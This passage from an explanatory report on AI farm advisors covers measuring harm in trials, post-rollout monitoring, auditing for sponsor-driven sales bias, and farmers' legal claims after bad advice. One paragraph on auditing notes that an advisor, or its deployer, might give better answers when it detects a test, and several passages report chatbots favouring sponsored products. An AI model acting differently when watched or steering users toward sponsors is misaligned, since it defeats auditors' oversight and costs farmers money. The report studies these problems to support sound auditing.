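FarmerChat's developer can also change its model, documents or instructions between a trial's first planting and last harvest, so the result may be an average over several versions. By the time researchers publish that result, farmers may be using a newer version, which may make different mistakes.

Some findings should last longer. If farmers can't afford the recommended inputs, a better model won't change that. But a good trial result shouldn't be treated as proof that later versions are safe, and deployers need a way to keep checking the advice after the researchers leave.

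### A good average can hide harm

Suppose an AI advisor's advice raises yields by 3% for nine in ten farmers but lowers them by 15% for the rest, who all grow the same minor crop. Yields would rise by 1.2% on average. A trial would show a small benefit or none, and the deployer could truthfully report that the advisor does no harm on average.

Something like this may have happened in a trial of AI business advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs an assistant based on GPT-4. Their published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

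The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Otis and colleagues, the difference came from which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Checking only the chatbot's answers would not have explained it. Farming differs from running a shop, but a struggling farmer could also pick the one suggestion that is too risky for a household without savings.

In the first season of the Odisha trial, farmers whose yields had been below the median before the trial harvested about 7% more with the service, while it made almost no difference to the others' harvests.

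The obvious remedy is to look at each crop, region and group separately, but only large losses can be detected in small groups. If a fifth of the Kenyan households grow a particular crop, each side of the comparison has about 300 growers. Under the same assumptions, the trial could detect a loss for that crop only if it were at least about 12%. If only half the growers follow the advice, the loss among those who do would have to be about 23%.

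Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the groups they are worried about before they see the harvest data. An AI advisor's logs can help them choose. If an agronomist has already found doubtful answers about millet in the logs, a lower millet harvest among users is much stronger evidence of bad advice than the same drop found by searching through 20 crops.

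### Cheaper ways to watch for harm

A deployer can't run a new trial for every update, but it can build comparisons into its normal work, for example by staggering the rollout. Few services can reach every village at once, so the deployer can randomly choose which villages go first and compare their harvests with those of the villages still waiting. This costs little if someone is already collecting harvest data.

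After the rollout, the deployer can keep a random group of users on the older version for a season. If the update fixes a known danger, such as a recipe that kills sesame, everyone should get it immediately. But many updates are only expected to be better, and for those it isn't clear which group faces the greater risk. Like the Nigerian trial, this method can't detect an error that both versions share.

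Comparing two versions across all farmers would be very inefficient, because most farmers would get the same advice from both. Suppose the versions differ for one farmer in ten, and the new advice lowers those farmers' yields by 5%. The average loss across all users is then 0.5%, and detecting it takes 160,000 farmers per group. The deployer can instead run each farmer's first question through both versions and follow up only the farmers whose two answers differ in substance. It then needs to follow up only 1,600 farmers per group. The deployer has to apply the same rule to both groups and use the first question, since later questions may depend on the first answer.

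Follow-up calls are a cheap way to collect results, but a satisfied user may still have lost money. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports high satisfaction in a study of 800 farmers who used AI advisors in Kenya and Bihar. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) describes a survey of 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya, so calling a few hundred users is practical. But even if none of 450 randomly chosen users reported a ruined crop, the true rate could be about 0.7%, by the rule of three, which would mean nearly 7,000 ruined crops among a million users.

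Callers can interview far fewer farmers if they ask about a specific harm. If bad spray recipes destroyed the crops of 1% of users, the average yield would fall by 1%, and a trial would need 40,000 farmers per group to detect the drop in the harvest. Suppose callers instead ask whether a spray damaged the crop, and the share who say yes is 0.5% without the advisor and 1.5% with it. About 1,600 farmers per group would then be enough, because far fewer other causes affect the answer than affect yield.

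Calling farmers to ask about losses can reveal only harm that they recognise. To find overuse of fertilizer, the caller would have to ask how much the farmer applied and what it cost, then compare the amount with what the field needed.

Satellites are cheapest to use when a deployer already knows where its users' fields are. They could help compare large groups over several seasons, but the Odisha trial shows that someone still has to weigh crops and update the plot boundaries. Clouds can also block the view, and Cole and colleagues chose areas where earlier images had little cloud. Satellite images also don't show what a farmer spent, so they would miss money wasted on a spray that had no effect.

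Complaints cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within days, while harvest data take months. Ama Krushi already watched for many farmers asking about the same problem in a short time, and sent advice to everyone in the area. A deployer could use the same method to look for its own mistakes. If it averages two reports a month of crops dying after a spray, eight or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 900 months. A deployer that watched 1,000 combinations of crop and district, each averaging two reports a month, would see about one false alarm a month. It could check each cluster against its logs to see whether the farmers had received the same recipe.

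A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that the advice is safe, because farmers don't report losses they haven't noticed. In the second season in Odisha, only 1% of surveyed farmers with access to the service submitted any question.

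## How could an outside auditor find sales bias in the advice?

An auditor can look for sales bias by testing the advice itself. In an advice audit, the auditor puts planned questions to an adviser, usually while posing as a customer, and compares the answers with a standard. Researchers have tested human sellers this way for years. An audit is much faster than a trial that measures harvests, which needs thousands of farmers and at least a season.

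### What pesticide dealers in Uganda said and did

In October and November 2019, researchers sent local farmers into pesticide shops in central and western Uganda as undercover customers. Each farmer used the same four memorised sentences to describe fall armyworm in their maize, didn't ask for a particular product, and bought a pesticide. An interviewer later questioned each seller, so the researchers could compare what sellers did with what they claimed to do.

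Of the 402 dealers interviewed, 97.0% considered it their responsibility to advise customers, but only 26.6% of the 94 undercover shoppers received any advice when they bought a pesticide. (Another count from the same visits gives 27 shoppers, or 29%.) About 97% of dealers said they commonly explained how to apply and handle pesticides, but only 24% of shoppers were told anything about this without asking. The shoppers bought 25 different brands, of which the agriculture ministry had approved only four for use against armyworm. Those four made up 53% of purchases, so nearly half of the shoppers bought a product that wasn't approved for armyworm.

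The dealers may not have been lying, since people can sincerely believe in a duty and overestimate how often they carry it out. But an auditor can't rely on such self-reports, whether they are dealers' interview answers, a deployer's promise that its AI advisor is neutral, or the chatbot's reply when a farmer asks if it favours any brand. The auditor has to check what the chatbot recommends to someone with a sick crop.

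The Ugandan audit can't show whether dealers recommended products to make more money. The researchers didn't analyse how each seller and shopper chose a product, and many dealers knew so little about active ingredients that ignorance could explain the unapproved purchases. Because every shopper bought something, the audit also couldn't show how often a dealer would tell a farmer to buy nothing. To detect a sales motive, an auditor has to vary what the customer needs, or what the seller would earn, and see whether the advice changes.

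### Varying the customer's needs and the seller's incentives

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) looked for sales bias among life insurance agents in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during a set period. Whole life insurance adds a savings plan, costs far more and pays the agent a commission many times larger. A customer who buys term insurance and puts the difference in a bank can get over six times as much value as one who buys whole life.

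The researchers trained people to visit agents with memorised scripts. Some said they wanted to protect their family at an affordable cost, which called for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save, which could justify whole life. Visitors also said they had heard that one of the two products was good, either from a friend or from a competing agent. The researchers assigned the eight resulting scripts at random. IFMR LEAD (2011), a research centre in India, reports 299 visits. The visitors didn't know what the study was testing, and an insurance agent hired by the researchers checked that they kept to their scripts.

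When the customer needed term insurance, only 5% of agents recommended it alone, while 74% recommended only whole life. Agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. They were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation when customers said they needed affordable cover, and 10 points more likely when customers said they had heard term insurance was good. An audit of an AI advisor should therefore include farmers who already have the wrong product in mind.

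From July 2010, a change in the law required the agents to disclose their commission on one type of investment-linked policy. Their recommendations of that policy fell by about 20 percentage points, but they mostly switched to whole life policies, which paid high commissions they still didn't have to disclose. They didn't recommend term insurance more often. This comparison is weaker because the mix of agents differed before and after the change, although the drop was sudden. The switch suggests that an auditor should check every product a deployer profits from, since bias can move from a labelled sponsor to an unlabelled one.

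In *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (2012), Currie, Lin and Meng varied the financial incentives of doctors in China and found that these incentives largely explained the overprescription of antibiotics. An auditor could test input dealers in a similar way by having half the undercover farmers say they will buy the product in another town. If those farmers hear more about free remedies than the others do, the prospect of a sale is probably influencing the advice.

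### Writing the questions

No audit of sales bias in a farm chatbot appears to have been published, but recent audits of shopping and travel assistants offer a good model. Complaints can't replace an audit. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people didn't notice the chatbot's persuasion. Even after learning which books were sponsored, only about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds about keeping their book.

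The auditor's questions should be worded the way farmers would ask them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI products with 117 shopping questions that real people had typed, including their spelling mistakes. A farm auditor could take questions from call-centre records or from conversations that farmers agree to share, including voice notes and Bengali typed in Latin letters. An auditor who writes like an analyst may get better advice than a farmer would, and so miss the bias. In the flight tests by Maier and colleagues, asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations.

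Each question also needs a fixed set of facts about the farm, which the auditor reveals only if the advisor asks. This tests whether the advisor asks about facts that could make a purchase unnecessary.

| What the farmer says | What the auditor reveals if asked | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| My rice leaves are turning yellow | The field has been under water for ten days | Drain the field and buy nothing |
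| My rice leaves are turning yellow | The field is drained, and a soil test shows low zinc | Apply zinc, from any suitable brand |
| There are planthoppers in my rice | There are only a few per plant, and many spiders | Wait and check again |
| Which of these two sprays should I buy? | Same ingredient, strength and price | Either one |

The audit needs both of the first two cases, because an advisor that always tells farmers to buy nothing would pass the first and fail the second. For a similar reason, Li included cases in the simulated shopping test where the sponsored product was the best choice.

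Unnecessary recommendations can come from a sales motive or from fear of blame. A sales motive becomes more likely if the recommendations are concentrated on products the deployer profits from.

The last case in the table tests for brand bias. The auditor asks the question twice, swapping the two brand names the second time. If the advisor keeps choosing the same name, the reason can't be the chemistry or the price. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, used this method on a larger scale. They gave four AI models sets of five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. They rotated the pages so that each appeared equally often in every position. The page's average rank (1 is best) was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Rewriting the text without changing the facts moved the average rank by only about 0.02 places.

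An auditor should use real brands on both sides of the comparison, because a test with invented brands may only show that the model is biased against unfamiliar names. That bias could still matter to farmers if it leads an advisor to overlook a cheap local product.

An outsider can swap names in a question but usually can't change who sponsors the advisor. An auditor with a test copy of the system could change the sponsor too. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, which kept them from mistaking a model's tendency to recommend one airline for the effect of sponsorship.

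### Setting the standard and running the test

Except for the brand swaps, the auditor needs experts to decide what good advice would be. The experts should work in the region, because approved products and suitable planting dates can vary within one country, as Singh and colleagues point out. They should have no income from sellers and write down the acceptable answers, including the cheapest adequate product, before seeing what the advisor recommends. An official guide is a useful starting point, but the Kenyan fertilizer package shows why it shouldn't be the only standard.

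The auditor then has to use the same app, voice line or messaging service as farmers. Many researchers find it easier to use a developer connection (an API), which lets a program send questions directly to the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the public version of ChatGPT and, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites, compared with 15% for Gemini. An audit through the API could miss a sponsor's influence that appears only in the app, or find a problem that farmers never encounter.

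A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question again, on average only 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. The true overlap was somewhat higher, because they counted different names for the same phone as different products. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about bias, whether it recommends an expensive pesticide or gives good advice.

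The auditor should save every answer with the date, location, account details and version of the system. The version may be hard to establish. ChatGPT didn't show logged-out users which model they were using, and researchers who asked the chatbot couldn't verify its reply. Repeating a small set of questions every week would help reveal unannounced changes.

### How many questions does it take?

Suppose an advisor recommends brand X in 20% of answers when it has no reason to favour it, and in 30% when it does. The auditor could compare answers from before and after the deployer signed a deal with the brand, or from a test copy with the sponsorship switched on and off. With the same 80% and 5% targets as the harvest trials, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two shares, the number of questions needed in each group is

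*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The whole test takes 580 answers, which a small team could collect in a few days. Detecting a 5% loss in harvests took at least 1,600 farmers per group for a season. The audit needs much less data because weather, pests and soil add no noise to the count of brand names. But it measures only the change in advice, so the auditor can't use it to work out how much money farmers lost.

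Smaller biases take more questions to detect. Telling a rate of 25% from one of 20% takes about 1,090 questions per group. To avoid false alarms, the auditor should name the suspect brand before testing, based on what is known about the deployer's funders and suppliers.

Repeated answers to one question tend to be alike, so asking a few questions many times is a poor way to reach 290 answers per group. The correction is the same as for farms in one village. If repeats have a correlation of 0.5, five answers to one question give about as much information as 1.7 answers to different questions. The auditor would then need 174 questions asked five times each, or 870 answers per group. Repeats help check how stable the advice is, but asking different questions gives a better estimate of the brand's share.

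The auditor can reduce the number of questions needed by asking each one twice, with and without the sponsor. The test then depends only on the pairs in which the recommendation changes. Suppose 15% of pairs switch to brand X when the sponsorship is on, and 5% switch away from it. The brand's share rises by ten percentage points, and about 155 pairs are enough to detect the increase.

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, used pairs to test an AI travel agent. A simulated traveller considered the same trip twice, once with a message from an AI that knew about commissions and once with a plain description. In 143 pairs, one model playing the traveller accepted the trip 7.7 percentage points more often after the sales message. For a second model the gap was 3.5 points, which was too small to rule out chance. Liu then extended that test to 270 pairs, and eight decisions changed in favour of the trip and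 none against. If the message had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all eight going the same way is

2 × (½)⁸ ≈ 0.8%

Liu had picked trips that the travellers were close to accepting, so the effect on all customers would probably be smaller.

### When a skewed result isn't a sales bias

An advisor may recommend a best-selling pesticide because it works well and every shop stocks it. Monaco and colleagues found that AI search tools mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. But in their controlled test, a well-known brand ranked no higher than a less-known real one when their pages were otherwise identical. Popular brands may therefore get some of their advantage from better products or from more information about them.

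Claims of popularity can also mislead a model. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced models' accuracy in choosing products by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. An auditor can best check for bias by comparing the advisor's recommendations with the experts' choices. If the advisor recommends brand X in 30% of cases and the experts would too, that share is not a sign of bias.

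Experts will sometimes disagree, especially about whether a pest is bad enough to spray. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had three people judge something much simpler, whether a message asked for shopping advice, and all three agreed on only 89% of messages. An auditor can accept several answers where competent agronomists differ, but that gives a biased advisor room to choose the most profitable one. The brand swaps avoid this problem because nobody needs to judge which product is better.

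Personalised answers are harder to audit. In the flight tests, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored ticket 62 percentage points more often to customers who seemed well off than to those who seemed poor, while for Claude 4.5 Opus the gap was two points. An audit with one imaginary farmer could miss a bias that affects others, so the auditor should vary the farm's size, the region, the farmer's budget and how much the farmer seems to know. A new account also can't reproduce a year of conversation like the one behind the Chuzhou sesame recipe, so some of the evidence should come from farmers who volunteer their own chats.

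The advisor may also behave differently when tested. A deployer could notice 300 questions coming from one phone number and send better answers to it, or a model might classify an unusually complete question as a test. Anagol and colleagues spaced repeat visits to the same agent at least four weeks apart to make agents less likely to discover the study. Auditors of an AI advisor can send their questions from many ordinary phones over several weeks. A stronger check is to compare the test answers with a random sample of the answers real farmers received, which requires the deployer's logs.

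### What only the deployer's records can show

Even a well-designed audit can't show why an AI advisor favours a brand, because a preference learned from old web pages can produce the same answers as one a manufacturer paid for. California's pesticide records let researchers study human advisors without their employers' cooperation, but no public record shows what an AI advisor recommended or who paid for it.

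An auditor could check contracts and accounts to see who pays the deployer and whether the amount depends on sales. They could use the ranking code, standing instructions and old versions of the product catalogue to find what changed after a deal, and the logs to count how many farmers received the advice. If the system also alerts dealers, the auditor could match those messages with later sales.

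An auditor with access to the ranking software could directly measure how profit affects its recommendations. The auditor could rerun a month of real questions with λ, the weight on the seller's margin, set to zero and count how many recommendations changed. This test needs no imaginary farmers or expert panel. If the software learned from sales data to favor high-margin products, there may be no single number to set to zero, and the auditor would have to retrain it without that data or test it with altered margins.

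Records also matter when the answers appear unbiased. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that correcting a system's behaviour can leave a conflict of interest intact, because the developer keeps the incentive and the control. Its main example is a company that profits from keeping users engaged, but the point also applies to an advisor whose owner sells pesticides, since that company could pass an audit in May and raise λ in June.

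An auditor's access to the advisor's records depends on who has power over the deployer. A ministry that hires a company to run its advisor can write access into the contract, and a charity's donors can make it a condition of their grant. Both have to do this before handing over the money, while they can still insist. The terms should also let the auditor choose which conversations to sample, with names, phone numbers and exact locations removed.

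Regulators can compel some companies to undergo audits. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the designation subjects it to independent audits and rules on researchers' access to data. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the compliance deadline as January 2027. A specialised farm advisor in Kenya or Bihar would not meet that threshold, however many local farmers relied on it. Where no such rule applies and no funder insists on access, the records may come out only through a whistle-blower or a government investigation, as with Practice Fusion's opioid alert.

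## Who is legally liable when a farmer loses a crop?

An audit can show that an AI advisor gives bad advice, but a farmer who has already followed that advice needs a legal claim to get compensation. What she has to prove depends on the country and the type of claim.

Suppose an onion grower asks a free AI advisor how to clear her weeds, and it recommends a herbicide that also kills onions. She buys and sprays it, and loses a crop worth $1,500. Few cases of bad advice are this clear, and she still has the whole conversation on her phone, but she would struggle to win under most of the laws described here. She can't sue the AI, because it isn't a legal person. She would have a better chance against a company that had sold her the herbicide and told her how to use it than against one that only offered a free app.

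### What the terms of service take away

To win a contract claim, the grower would have to prove that the provider broke a promise it made to her about the advice. Providers currently promise very little. Under Digital Green's *Terms of Use* (2025), which cover FarmerChat, users "should not rely on the Services or any User Output for advice". Under Plantix's *Terms of Use* (2023), users accept "full risk and responsibility" for using the app's information. Farmers Business Network, an American company that sells farm inputs, also offers an AI advisor called Norm. Under its *Terms and Conditions of Using Norm*, any "specific product recommendations or comparative claims should be disregarded."

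Digital Green also caps its liability at $100, about 7% of the onion grower's loss. Disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. The arbitration is in English, and California law governs the contract. Farmers can opt out of arbitration by sending a message through the chatbot within 30 days of registering, but few are likely to know this.

The terms can leave a farmer owing the provider money. If the grower's spray drifted onto a neighbour's beans and the neighbour sued Digital Green, the grower might have to pay for Digital Green's defence. Precision Farming Dealer, an American trade publication, warns farmers about similar clauses in farm data platforms' contracts.

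Digital Green's terms also bar farmers from bringing claims as a group, which matters most when the same error affects many of them. Suppose a claim costs $2,000, mostly for an agronomist's report, and has a 50% chance of recovering $1,500. The average recovery would be $750, so the claim would not be worth bringing alone. If 100 growers had lost their onions to the same recipe, a group claim would let them split the cost of the report for less than $20 each, although each would still have to prove her own loss.

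A court may be less likely to enforce these clauses if the farmer counts as a consumer, because laws against unfair terms usually protect consumers more than businesses. Digital Green's terms limit use to "legitimate business purposes", and Plantix's limit it to "personal use". But a court would normally look at what the farmer was doing, and growing onions for sale looks like a business, even if the grower is poor.

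Plantix's disclaimer may be easier to defeat because German law governs its terms. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and they generally don't let a company exclude liability for its own gross negligence. But the farmer would still have to sue in Berlin and prove that the company was at fault.

California law generally lets a business limit its liability for ordinary carelessness, but not for fraud or deliberate harm. The $100 cap would therefore be much harder to defend if a deployer had secretly taken money to recommend a product. Nothing suggests that Digital Green has done this, and it states in its terms that it doesn't sell or endorse inputs. If an audit found that another deployer had a hidden sponsor, a farmer could claim much more than $100.

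A farmer who hears the AI's advice from a field agent may never have accepted any terms. In that case, the disclaimers might not bind her, but she would also have no contract to sue on.

### When careless advice is a legal wrong

Without a contract, the onion grower could claim that the advice was negligent. The details vary by country, but she would usually have to prove that:

- the adviser owed her a duty to take care
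- the advice was wrong, and the adviser had been careless
- she reasonably relied on it
- it caused her loss.

Courts are cautious about claims over careless advice because one statement can reach a huge number of people. They are especially cautious about purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Killing a crop with herbicide usually counts as property damage, whereas money wasted on unnecessary fertilizer is a purely financial loss.

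A South African farmer won a case like this against a herbicide company in *Bayer South Africa (Pty) Ltd. v Frost* (1991), decided by the Supreme Court of South Africa. Hamilton Frost leased farms where onions and wheat grew among the vineyards. In 1985 a technical adviser from Bayer told local farmers that a helicopter could safely spray vines with a new herbicide called Sting. The adviser assured them that the spray would land no more than three to five metres beyond the vines and said the company had tested this. Another Bayer representative looked at Frost's fields and repeated the assurance. Some of the spray landed 100 metres or more away and badly damaged the onions and wheat. The two sides agreed that the loss was R55,000, about 16 times the price of the herbicide.

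All five judges found for Frost, but they disagreed about why. Three held that Bayer had been negligent. The company knew that Frost's farm was relying on it for technical information about a new product, and it had not done the drift tests that its adviser described. Chief Justice Corbett rejected the argument that farmers could protect themselves by demanding a guarantee, calling this "a counsel of perfection".

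The other two judges were not convinced that the assurance was false, because badly set nozzles or poor flying might have carried the spray too far. They ruled for Frost on the contract instead, because Bayer had agreed to supervise the spraying and had implicitly guaranteed the result. Frost therefore didn't have to prove which mistake had caused the damage.

The onion grower could prove what the advisor told her more easily than Frost could, because she has the conversation on her phone and Frost needed a witness. The rest of her case is weaker, because nobody from the app looked at her field, supervised the spraying or sold her the herbicide. She might also have to rule out a wrong dose or a dirty sprayer as the cause of the damage.

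A deployer might argue that it isn't responsible for what its chatbot says. Air Canada made this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but a web page it linked to correctly stated that they could not apply after travelling. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

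The ruling helps farmers but carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt was also a paying customer asking about the airline's own rules, which the airline could easily have checked. And the tribunal never decided whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline referred to its contract terms without producing them. A company deploying a farming advisor would presumably produce its terms.

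The grower would also have to prove carelessness. According to Precision Farming Dealer, a court would ask whether a reasonable crop adviser would have made the same recommendation. Recommending a herbicide that kills the crop would clearly fail that test. But a deployer could argue that its system makes fewer mistakes than most human advisers, and that one bad answer doesn't prove carelessness.

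The grower's best reply would be to identify a cheap safeguard that the deployer had left out. A well-known formula from American negligence law treats leaving out a precaution as careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose an advisor answers a million questions a year, and one in 100,000 answers kills a crop worth $1,500. The expected loss is $15,000 a year. If checking each herbicide against the crop named on its label would cost $10,000 a year and prevent these losses, leaving out the check would be careless. KrishokTech's designers in Bangladesh have already built a similar safeguard, so a deployer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of it.

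### What a Chinese court expects from a chatbot's provider

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a case in which a general chatbot invented a campus when a user asked about university admissions. The chatbot then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that the user could not reasonably rely on it. The court also classed generative AI as a service, not a product, so users have to prove that the provider was at fault. Sixth Tone reports that they also have to show actual harm, which this user had not suffered.

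The provider won partly because it had used standard methods to improve accuracy and displayed clear warnings. But the court added that questions involving personal or property safety call for a conspicuous warning at the right time and place. The sesame farmer in Chuzhou would therefore have a stronger claim than this user, because he lost a real crop and the spray plan itself contained no warning. The provider could still argue that he should have read the herbicide's label.

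A warning may protect the provider from liability even if it does not help the farmer avoid a loss. Users will stop reading a notice that appears on every answer. A court that wants warnings to prevent losses would have to ask whether the notice was specific enough to make a farmer stop before spraying.

### How much of the crop could she claim?

Even if the onion grower proves negligence, she may not recover $1,500. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal aimed to restore the position Moffatt would have been in without the false information. For a crop, the calculation is roughly

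damages = value of crop without the bad advice − value harvested − costs saved

If weeds would have destroyed a fifth of the onions anyway, the crop was worth $1,200. If she also saved $200 in harvest labour, her loss was $1,000. Many courts would reduce her damages if she had ignored a clear warning on the label. If the court put 30% of the blame on her, she would get $700.

She would need evidence for each of these figures, such as records of earlier harvests and local prices, and photos of the field before spraying. Small farmers often keep few records, so a provider can dispute the size of the loss even when it can't defend the advice.

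Hidden losses are much harder to recover. If the advisor had recommended an onion variety that yielded 3% less than the best one, the grower would have lost $45, which is too little to sue over even if she had noticed.

### The European Union's new product rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An AI advisor placed on the market before then stays under the older rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

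Several of the directive's rules would help the onion grower:

- It covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a claim under the directive.
- A deployer that puts its own name on the advisor counts as its manufacturer, even if another firm built the model. The model's developer can also be liable if the model was a defective component.
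- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs and old versions of its documents. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If she proves a defect that typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes that it caused hers. The company can try to disprove either presumption.

The shop's mistakes would not reduce what the company owes her, though her own could. She could still claim the full amount if the shop sold her the herbicide without asking about the crop.

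But it isn't clear that a bad answer counts as a defective product. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. The EU's top court made a similar distinction under the older rules in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who did so had a skin reaction, but the court held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

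A deployer would argue that a spray recipe is information too. The grower would reply that the defect was in the software that produced it. Her argument is stronger if the program mixed up two crops, which is a fault in the software, than if it accurately repeated an error in a ministry's guide. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat bad AI advice as information or as a software defect.

### Why it matters who eats the onions

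The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so if the grower sells all her onions, she will probably get no compensation under it for the dead crop.

If her family eats some of the onions, she has a better argument. The European Union says in the preamble to its directive that property used both privately and professionally should qualify for compensation. Suppose the family normally eats a quarter of the crop. She can claim for all of it if a court treats the whole field as mixed-use property, but for only a quarter if the court separates the onions meant for the kitchen from those meant for sale. A farmer who grows the family's vegetables in a separate plot would find it harder to claim for the main field. The directive doesn't settle how to divide a crop that is still in the ground.

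Under this rule, a farmer who eats part of the crop and sells the rest might recover the value of a whole field, while a poorer neighbour who sells everything gets nothing. The directive aims to protect people rather than companies, so the rule makes some sense for a factory, but it fits poorly with a household whose farm is both its business and its food supply.

The exclusion doesn't apply to injuries. If a wrong dose poisoned the grower while she was spraying, she could claim even if her farm was entirely commercial. But financial loss alone doesn't qualify, so the directive wouldn't cover money spent on a spray she didn't need.

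The directive covers products on the EU market, so farmers in India or Kenya will usually have to rely on the law where they live. The farmers who depend most on AI advisors are therefore mostly not covered by the directive.

### Consumer law in India and South Africa

Indian farmers have won cases over bad seed by bringing claims as consumers. In *National Seeds Corporation v. Madhusudhan Reddy* (2012), India's Supreme Court upheld compensation for farmers whose crops had failed. The court held that the farmers were consumers because they farmed to earn a living, rejecting the corporation's argument that they had bought the seed for a commercial purpose. It also rejected the argument that the farmers needed a laboratory test of the seed, since farmers who have sown all their seed have none left to test.

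This approach suits small farmers much better than the EU's rule on professional property, but India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services. Although a farmer can claim under the Act if she pays for bad seed, she generally can't if she loses the same crop because of a free app's advice. She could still sue for negligence in an ordinary civil court, but that is usually slower and more expensive.

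A consumer claim would be easier if the farmer paid for a subscription. It might also be easier if the farmer used the service free but other users paid. In *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court held that patients treated free could claim as consumers if the hospital charged other patients. A farmer could argue that the same rule should apply to AI advisors, but this is only an analogy.

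The onion grower did pay for the herbicide, so she could consider a claim against the dealer. But the product wasn't defective if it killed the plants its label said it would kill. She would have to show that the dealer recommended it for onions, or at least knew she planned to spray onions, and the chat on her phone wouldn't prove either.

South Africa's Consumer Protection Act of 2008 might avoid the EU's dispute over whether advice is a product, because its definition of goods includes information and software. But the Act generally covers goods supplied in exchange for something of value, so it may not cover a free app. A farmer could argue that her data counts as something of value, since Digital Green's terms, for example, give it broad rights to use farmers' questions. If the adviser also sold the farmer the product, the Frost judgment offers a better-tested basis for a claim.

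### When the adviser is the government

Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's AI advisor, raises the question of whether farmers can sue the state over bad advice. The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* lists accountability among the platform's three main challenges.

Many countries give the state some immunity from negligence claims. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not for misrepresentation or for decisions involving policy choices. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court used the exception for policy choices to overturn damages awarded to the families of fishermen who drowned in a storm the weather service had not predicted.

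Indian courts have held the state liable for some ordinary government activities. In *N. Nagendra Rao v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (1994), the Supreme Court ordered the state to compensate a trader after officials seized fertilizer and let it spoil. That case involved goods in the officials' care, though, and a court might be less willing to make the state pay for losses caused by advice it gives to millions of people.

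A farmer would also have to show that the state owed her a duty of care as an individual, which is easier with personal advice than with a general radio bulletin. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, from the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, describes advice tailored to each farmer's location, crop and climate. The more closely the service matches that description, the harder it is to argue that farmers shouldn't rely on it.

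The government could point to a disclaimer in its defense. The Department of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Disclaimer*, on a farm payment scheme's website, excludes the government's own IT agency from liability for any loss from using the site. A similar notice on an AI advisor would make it harder for farmers to prove they relied on the advice, though few farmers using a voice line would see it.

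### The complaints against India's weather office

Some farmers have gone to the police instead of suing. In 2017, farmers from a village in Maharashtra's Beed district filed a police complaint against the India Meteorological Department. According to NDTV, they had spent heavily on seed, fertilizer, pesticides and labour because the department had forecast good rain. The rain stopped after a brief wet spell, and the farmers said their sowing was wasted. They accused officials of colluding with seed and pesticide manufacturers to inflate the forecast.

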